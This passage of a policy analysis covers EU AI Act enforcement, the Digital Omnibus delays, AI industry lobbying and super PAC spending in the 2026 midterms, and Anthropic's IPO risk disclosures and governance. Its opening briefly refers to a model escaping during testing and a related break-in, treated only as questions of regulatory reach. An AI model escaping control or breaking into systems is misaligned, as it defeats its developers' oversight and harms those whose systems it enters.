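The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, before release. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three colleagues say that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Euractiv reported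 that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. OpenAI may have agreed with the Commission's reading or just been careful.

Companies also have reason to expect cautious enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office had 38 people on its safety team and 34 on compliance. President Trump had just warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. That dependence helps developers even if they don't threaten to leave.

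### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, publicly asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. At about the same time, Mistral was preparing to comply by committing to the code of practice.

The EU granted part of the request in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026. The dates in the table come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

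| Rules | Date they apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | No delay |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labeling deepfakes | August 2026 | No general delay |
| High-risk uses | December 2, 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Postponed |
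| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content | December 2, 2026 | Added |

The delay in the Omnibus mostly helps companies that build or sell AI for particular uses, such as hiring software. It did not reduce what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google must do about catastrophic risk, so a company can welcome the package without having won anything on frontier safety. Critics who call it a retreat on AI safety need to specify which rules they mean.

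Developers have extra time for older models, though not because of the Omnibus. Hill notes that the AI Office can enforce the rules on models already on the market only from August 2027, two years after the duties began. The delay matters less than it sounds because AI companies replace their leading models within months.

The EU made a larger concession on liability when it shelved separate proposed rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm their tools cause. Benifei and his three colleagues now call the lack of such rules one of several gaps in the law. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly said "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website after its developer has sold access to it. The SAFE AI Act would make the developer pay in that case.

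### Products that Europe did not get

Companies have sometimes withheld products from the EU, but the best-known cases concern other laws. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the bloc's competition rules for digital platforms. A month later Meta told Axios it would not release its next Llama models that could handle images in the EU, because the regulatory environment was too "unpredictable". Its concern was how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data, and it said the AI Act was not the problem.

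Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the US government sharply limited the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. An EU official said the same thing could happen again. The Act lets the Commission examine models that companies offer in Europe, but gives the EU little leverage over a dangerous model that the United States keeps at home.

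## How much do they spend on lobbying and elections, and what has it bought?

Outsiders can track some of what AI companies spend on American politics because companies report their federal lobbying every quarter and super PACs report their spending to the Federal Election Commission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter. Two rival networks of AI super PACs spent more than $100 million on that year's midterm elections. It is much harder to tell whether the money changed any laws.

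### What a lobbying report leaves out

A company's quarterly lobbying report gives its total spending and lists the subjects it lobbied on. The company does not have to divide the total among the subjects or say which side it took on a bill. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, the total therefore can't show what the company wanted from a bill or whether it got it.

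Anthropic's lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 included children's online safety, chip exports, Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence" and a bill on who pays for data centers' electricity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI's included safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) adds copyright to OpenAI's list. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the $2.11 million it spent went to frontier safety bills.

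A company's lobbying can also grow for reasons that have little to do with safety bills. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In early 2026 it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it listed defense procurement among its lobbying subjects. The next quarter, the Commerce Department shut down two of its models. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met Commerce officials and members of both chambers of Congress that quarter.

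Most companies' totals leave out state lobbying, so they do not cover the campaigns over SB 53, the Illinois audit or the Massachusetts evaluations. They also leave out issue advertising, grants to research groups, and policy staff who write essays and draft bills without contacting officials. In late 2025 the pro-industry nonprofit Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal AI law that would override state laws, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). That is more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

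Two lobbying reports for the same quarter may not measure the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI use the definition in the lobbying law, while Nvidia uses one from the tax code, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public but covers contacts with fewer federal officials. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the three companies' third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million, but the totals they reported add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the accounting methods.

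### What the companies report

The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars. The 2023 figures come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's latest total. A dash means these sources give no figure.

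| Company | Q3 2023 | Q3 2025 | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 0.05 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.0 or less | – | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 3.0 | 3.6 | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 9.36 | 2.4 | 2.69 | At least 2.0 |
| Nvidia | – | 1.9 | 4.9 | – | 1.25 | 2.15 |
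| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.12 | 1.3 | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic's spending has grown enormously since it first registered to lobby in 2023, while Meta's has barely changed. In the latest quarter, Meta still spent slightly more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined. But Meta lobbies on privacy and children's online safety as well as AI, so it may well spend less than Anthropic on frontier safety bills.

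Nvidia's lobbying spending has grown from $640,000 in all of 2024 to more than three times that in a single quarter. It lobbies mainly on chip exports, and it is the company whose lobbying most plausibly worked, since it won permission in December 2025 to sell H200 chips in China. However, its chief executive had also pressed for this in person, and the decision concerned trade rather than safety.

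Totals for the whole field are even less useful for judging lobbying on safety legislation. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. But many organizations that lobby on AI don't build it. Those that listed AI as a lobbying subject in 2023 included Coca-Cola, Nike and Major League Baseball. Issue One (2026), a political reform group, found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Those lobbyists also work on other issues, such as taxes and tariffs.

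Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies were lobbying as much for government support as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). This is another reason not to treat a record quarter of lobbying spending as a measure of resistance to safety rules.

### How the super PAC networks work

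The AI networks follow a model from the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the crypto super PAC Fairshake built up a huge fund for the 2024 elections, then used some of it to oppose candidates who favored strict crypto rules and some to support friendly candidates in both parties. A fund like this can influence politicians even if it spends nothing on their races, because they can see what happened to other candidates.

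Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. It has an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. In October 2026, a third arm, Building the Future, began running ads in favor of data centers. The network also includes Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter tracking the industry's political money.

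Separate arms let one super PAC network send opposing messages in different races. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big, one of the network's arms, told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while the network promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

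Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. These donors also give to other political causes, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the total at $116 million for Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million for the Brockmans, mostly for Republicans.

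Public First, which supports stricter AI rules, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It too has an arm for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not have to name its donors. Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. That condition probably limits election spending less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for staff and issue campaigns, leaving other donors' money free for elections. Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder and notes that critics accuse the company of promoting policies that would help its own business.

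Public First says it spent more on the elections than Leading the Future, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that wants tighter control of AI, was wrong about that spending when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Meta set up four super PACs of its own, mainly for state elections, and gave them $65 million, including $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California group. Two of them returned $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which cites New York Times reporting. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

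Elon Musk, who heads xAI, was the largest spender tied to a frontier developer. He put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, about eight times as much as Leading the Future spent. Musk has many political aims and several other companies, so it would be a mistake to count that sum as AI money.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, as its first target. Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor had not yet signed. The network called the act an example of state laws that would slow American progress and help China. It then spent about $8 million against Bores in the Democratic primary, more than twice what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

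Bores came second on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher would probably be no friendlier to the group in Congress than Bores. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that after winning, he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

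The industry did not attack Lasher the same way, even though he had backed the same law. That suggests the network cared more about punishing the act's leading sponsor than about how the district's next representative would vote. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that criticizes the industry, said the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers out of working on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

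The attacks may have helped Bores. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode wants stricter AI rules, but an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) also found that the ads seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. Neither account separates a backlash against the attacks from the effect of the $15 million that Public First spent promoting him. Public First could not claim success either. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Public First had wanted to say it elected a champion of AI regulation.

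Leading the Future also lost donors because of the campaign. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The 2026 results, and why the totals differ

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These figures come from a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit.

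Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, summarizing TechCrunch. Bloomberg did not report any spending against him by Leading the Future. Wiener was already one of the best-known legislators in California, so his win is weak evidence that Public First's money mattered, but it shows that writing two frontier safety bills did not end his career.

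In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law, unseated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans and that a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. But Democrats gained seats across the country, so Rutinel might have won without either group's spending.

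Leading the Future's largest general election effort failed. It and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent more than $500,000 on each of two other Republicans who lost, in North Carolina and Montana.

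Other counts of the AI money give quite different totals. White's tracker shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while Bloomberg's figures for the two networks add up to at least $117 million. A tracker of congressional races would exclude the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. Public First's own figure may include transfers to other committees or work by its nonprofit that a tracker would leave out.

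Three sources give different totals for spending on the Bores race alone. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks, and Bloomberg's figures add up to about $23 million. Fortune's add up to $27 million because they include other groups that wanted stricter AI rules.

Fundraising totals also vary with what they include. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's tracker shows that the network's super PACs have raised $80.8 million. The larger figure can include gifts to the nonprofit and pledges, such as the one Brockman dropped. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to all the industry's political groups, including groups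 that support opposing policies.

The spending can also be hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, mostly because of which races the networks chose. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and eight who each have an even chance, should expect 42 wins even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future got 41 wins in its 48 races. The real odds in those races were different, but many of its candidates were in safe seats.

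The distortion can be large, as with Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Sorting races by how close they are is more informative than a simple win rate. White's tracker counts a general election as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one side (White sets out the method in *Election results*). Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The spending is therefore weak evidence of whether the networks could win close races in November, and the national swing to Democrats makes the few cases hard to interpret.

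A seat that is safe in November may still have a close primary, though, so backing a candidate there doesn't necessarily inflate a group's win rate. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, and its side sometimes lost. AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois Democratic primaries and mostly lost, according to Brown (2026), *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*.

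California's legislative races are probably the best evidence that the industry's money worked. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on them, and at least nine of the Democrats they backed won seats. California Leads, which Meta and Google mostly fund, spent $17 million, and Meta's own committee spent $2.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026).

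One losing candidate, the labor leader Ada Briceño, led her nearest Democratic rival in her own polling before outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of that money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. A candidate's private poll is not strong evidence, but the sum was large for a state Assembly primary. Her supporters included two gambling businesses, which spent $500,000 on her behalf.

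KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that, according to analysts, the tech groups won mostly by backing Democrats in safe districts. Not all the donors want weaker AI rules. Larsen, who helped fund the largest group, wants California to stop data center construction until it has regulated AI further. KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026) points out that eight of the nine winners are new to the legislature, so nobody knows how they will vote.

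### What would count as influence

A Democrat in a safe seat may fear a well-funded primary challenger more than a Republican opponent in November, so the campaign against Bores could have led other legislators to propose fewer or weaker safety bills. So far there is little sign of this. Illinois's governor signed the audit law 13 days after Bores lost, and the Massachusetts Senate passed its stricter bill a month after the primary. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current session, according to POGO. But counts of bills leave out any that legislators were too frightened to write, so the best evidence would come from interviews with legislators and their staff.

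Votes are easier to observe but hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who emphasizes "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". If he votes for light regulation, he may have planned to anyway. The evidence of influence would be stronger if lawmakers who received such support began to vote differently from similar lawmakers who did not. But none of the three frontier bills in Congress has reached a floor vote, and the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state laws came before Leading the Future existed.

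Some of the candidates the network supported have already disappointed it. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after the network had spent more than $2 million on ads for him. McAdams, one of its biggest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after winning. Politicians also have to consider voters, two-thirds of whom told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

The crypto industry's experience suggests that even far more money may not be enough to pass a law. The Senate failed to advance the industry's priority bill, the Clarity Act, by 49 votes to 50 in September 2026, after two crypto companies alone spent $18 million on lobbying, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*. Crypto did better with the executive branch, where the Trump administration closed the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team in April 2025, though Trump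 may have wanted to anyway.

Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because a bill must get through both chambers and past the president. But deadlock would give Leading the Future only part of what it wants. Developers would face no new federal duties, but the California, New York and Illinois laws would stay in force, and other states could add to them. The network's main aim is to override those laws, which requires Congress to act. Deadlock would disappoint Public First too, though it would at least keep the state rules.

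Changes to a bill's text are better evidence of influence than win rates or lobbying totals. The text of SB 1047 changed after Anthropic's letter, and the text of SB 53 changed after the Business Software Alliance's. Neither campaign would have appeared in a federal lobbying report.

Bill language in Congress has recently shifted against Leading the Future, since none of the three frontier bills would now override stronger state laws. Without the industry's spending, Trahan might have given up even more of the FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause. Checking this would require the earlier drafts and a record of who asked for each change.

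## How do investors weigh regulation?

When a company first sells shares to the public, US law requires it to describe the risks to investors' money in a prospectus. This gives investors better evidence of how much the company expects a law to cost it than a lobbying report does, since a lobbying report doesn't show the expected cost. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, about three and a half weeks before it listed on Nasdaq.

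Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 pages of risk factors in its filing when it went public in June. The length is weak evidence that Anthropic is the riskier company, because companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits by shareholders who lose money. Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, said long lists are common, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

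### General warnings and specific ones

Anthropic warned that AI laws are changing quickly across jurisdictions and create uncertainty about developing and selling AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Almost any AI company could give the same warning, and investors can't learn from it which law concerns Anthropic or how much money is at stake.

Anthropic was much more specific about its conflicts with the Trump administration. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned that something similar could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic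 warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Investors can learn much more from this disclosure because it identifies the products affected and how the company lost sales.

Officials took those actions under powers they already had, not under safety legislation. Anthropic told investors that the government might single it out because of its positions on AI safety. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) lists the possible consequences, including investigations, uneven enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic expects to continue its political advocacy anyway.

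The same fear probably shaped the court-order rule in Anthropic's leaked draft bill. A law with clear grounds for blocking a model could make Anthropic's shares less risky, but only if it also limited the government's existing powers. If Congress added a new blocking power and left the export law unchanged, officials would have two ways to shut down a model.

Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. Its shareholders therefore have a financial interest in how careful OpenAI and xAI are. Safety legislation that binds every developer protects those shareholders from a risk Anthropic can't control, so even investors who care only about money have a good reason to support it.

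Other rules could cost shareholders a lot without making models safer. Anthropic mentioned local opposition to data centers, which could lead to new requirements and charges. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* suggested that the company had timed its listing well, because the midterms would probably produce a more hostile Congress. Much of the hostility Engadget described was about data centers' use of electricity, water and tax breaks, so Congress could raise Anthropic's costs without passing any of the frontier safety bills.

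### What caution could cost shareholders

Anthropic told investors that it already restricts or delays products for safety reasons, citing its limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It also said it had chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for its research and safety priorities. Both examples come from a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The limited release is better evidence of a sacrifice, because skipping the generators also left more computing power for research that could make Anthropic's other products more profitable.

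The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it might discover a model's abilities only after selling it, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

Anthropic's computing contracts make any interruption in sales more damaging. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it has promised to pay roughly $500 billion for chips and data centers, much of it whether or not it uses them. Some contracts last ten years. If Anthropic paid the total evenly over ten years, it would owe $50 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the year to September. Its revenue is growing very fast, so this gap doesn't mean it will go bankrupt. But if regulators blocked a model that brought in a quarter of its sales, the company would lose about $45 million in sales a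 day at its third-quarter rate and still owe most of its computing bills.

A waiting period like the one Amodei proposed in November would hurt shareholders less at first, because Anthropic could still sell its newest model while its engineers waited 60 or 90 days to use it to build the next one. Shareholders would bear the cost later, when the next model arrived late.

Investors would also care whether regulation made rivals wait too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. He thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. That criticism is fair if Anthropic would give up a lead to avoid a catastrophe, because shareholders should know that before they buy. If it would not, the prospectus is accurate and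 the company's public image is too flattering.

Investors can't estimate how much a stricter safety standard would add to Anthropic's costs, because the company gave no figure for its safety spending. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during one week in July, but that figure leaves out salaries and outside testing.

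Anthropic also doubts that the insurance industry has the expertise or capacity to insure it against a catastrophic accident. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so victims would bear any damage beyond what the company and its insurers could pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Published safety plans already provide some of this information, but they focus more on what a company will do about a danger than on who would pay for the damage.

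### Who can outvote the founders?

Public shareholders can do little if they think Anthropic is too cautious or too reckless. The table draws on accounts from the Los Angeles Times and Mowshowitz.

| Class of share | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | The seven co-founders, who share a single share | 50.1% on most matters |
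| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees | Elects most of the board, with a limit on one seat |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | None until sold, when the shares become Class A |
| E | Employees | Special matters only |

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' 50.1% of the vote also applies to shareholder proposals. If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish a yearly estimate of what safety laws would cost it, the founders could defeat the proposal even if every other shareholder voted for it.

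Companies can lose money by ignoring such proposals. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The case suggests that activists can notice a legal risk long before it becomes expensive, though it doesn't prove that adopting the proposals would have saved Meta the money.

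Anthropic's trust is meant to keep the company to its mission, but its power is limited. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and shareholders, including the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust may therefore be unable to form a board majority that the founders dislike.

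Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of its shares, and that shareholders might find it hard to replace directors and managers, as Jarvis (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Analysts had been treating control of the company as a financial question well before the terms were public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a company with a public mission. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the filing but thought the details could move it anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5.

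A paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examines companies that let a guardian of their mission override investors. Fortune (2026) counts three such companies, and says one failed spectacularly, another "already melted down once" and the third is Anthropic. Three cases are far too few to predict how Anthropic will do, but they give investors good reason to ask what happens when the guardian and the managers disagree.

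### What directors owe shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of an ordinary company must act in its best interests. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a public benefit corporation's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

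The law doesn't assign weights to these interests. If Anthropic's board delayed a model for 90 days and lost $3 billion in sales, a shareholder could sue, but Anthropic says the law protects directors who make an informed decision, have no personal stake in it and consider all three interests. The same protection would apply if the board considered all three and released the model early, so the structure allows the board to be cautious but doesn't require much caution.

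Only shareholders can sue the board for neglecting the mission, and they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would have cost $30 billion, but many investment funds and some rich individuals could meet the $2 million threshold. They would have few precedents to rely on, though, and no law requires an independent audit of whether the company is following its mission.

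OpenAI's charter is stricter than Anthropic's on safety and security, where its board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. OpenAI's directors could therefore ignore lost sales when delaying a model for safety, while Anthropic's would have to show that their board had balanced shareholders' interests with others. OpenAI's rule protects better against commercial pressure, provided that the board is honest about which decisions concern safety.

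Directors of ordinary companies can support safety legislation too. Courts usually defer to informed business decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest, and a board could reasonably conclude that a law preventing a disaster would make the company more valuable over time. Alphabet's and Microsoft's duty to shareholders therefore doesn't force them to oppose regulation.

The difference between a public benefit corporation and an ordinary company matters more when somebody tries to buy it. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a public benefit corporation, unlike an ordinary company, need not seek the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duty by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic is a public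 benefit corporation, so its directors could refuse a high offer from a buyer they did not trust with its models.

### Why OpenAI waited and Anthropic did not

Sam Altman said on September 11 that it would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, "given everything happening with safety". He said the company had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

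Safety was probably not the only reason. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning toward a listing in 2027, with the rise and fall of SpaceX's shares a major consideration. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees the company would be public in 2027 but left open an earlier date. She also noted it had raised $122 billion in March, as Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* reported. So OpenAI gave up little by waiting. Safety may explain why Altman ruled out 2026 completely, but the company was already planning on 2027.

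OpenAI said in June that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". Going public doesn't change a public benefit corporation's legal mission, but it adds investors who can sell at any time and expect regular financial reports. Delaying a model would once have led to a private conversation with a few large backers, but it can now cause the share price to fall, which would also affect employees who own shares.

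Anthropic was preparing to market its shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown on September 12, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. The company went ahead with its listing on November 19, and eleven days later Amodei published principles that would let regulators block its models.

This probably didn't breach any duty to the new shareholders. Anthropic had told them that it would keep speaking out on AI policy and that its board might not put their interests first. The rules Amodei was asking for would also bind rivals, which could protect Anthropic's position. Shareholders would have a stronger complaint if the company slowed down on its own, though the founders could still outvote them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

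Going public may also help outsiders judge the company. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out more information, partly because listed companies want to earn investors' trust. That could help legislators learn more about what a delay or an audit costs. Shareholders can ask questions even though the founders' control limits what they can do with the information.

### The venture investors' case

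Venture investors often argue that the fixed cost of compliance favors large companies. David Sacks, a venture investor and then Trump's AI adviser, went further in 2025, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and of hurting start-ups with exaggerated warnings. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53's revenue threshold exempted start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

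Amodei's reply is convincing on cost. If compliance costs a covered company $10 million a year and a start-up has a 2% chance of ever reaching the threshold, the start-up's expected cost is at most $200,000 a year, and it would pay only after becoming rich enough to afford it. That should barely affect a venture investor's decision to fund the company.

The investors can answer that legislators might lower the threshold, and that rules on releasing models cost companies much more than paperwork does. That worry is reasonable for the MONITOR Act's licensing rule. An established company can earn money from its older products while it waits for approval, but a start-up with one model and six months of cash may not survive the wait. A licensing law therefore needs a firm deadline for approval decisions, even if it also has a size threshold.

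Investors' argument about open models is better, because a size threshold can't help a start-up if liability leads Meta to stop publishing the weights that the start-up builds on. Many start-ups could limit their losses by switching to strong open models from Chinese developers, but then American rules would do less for safety than lawmakers hoped.

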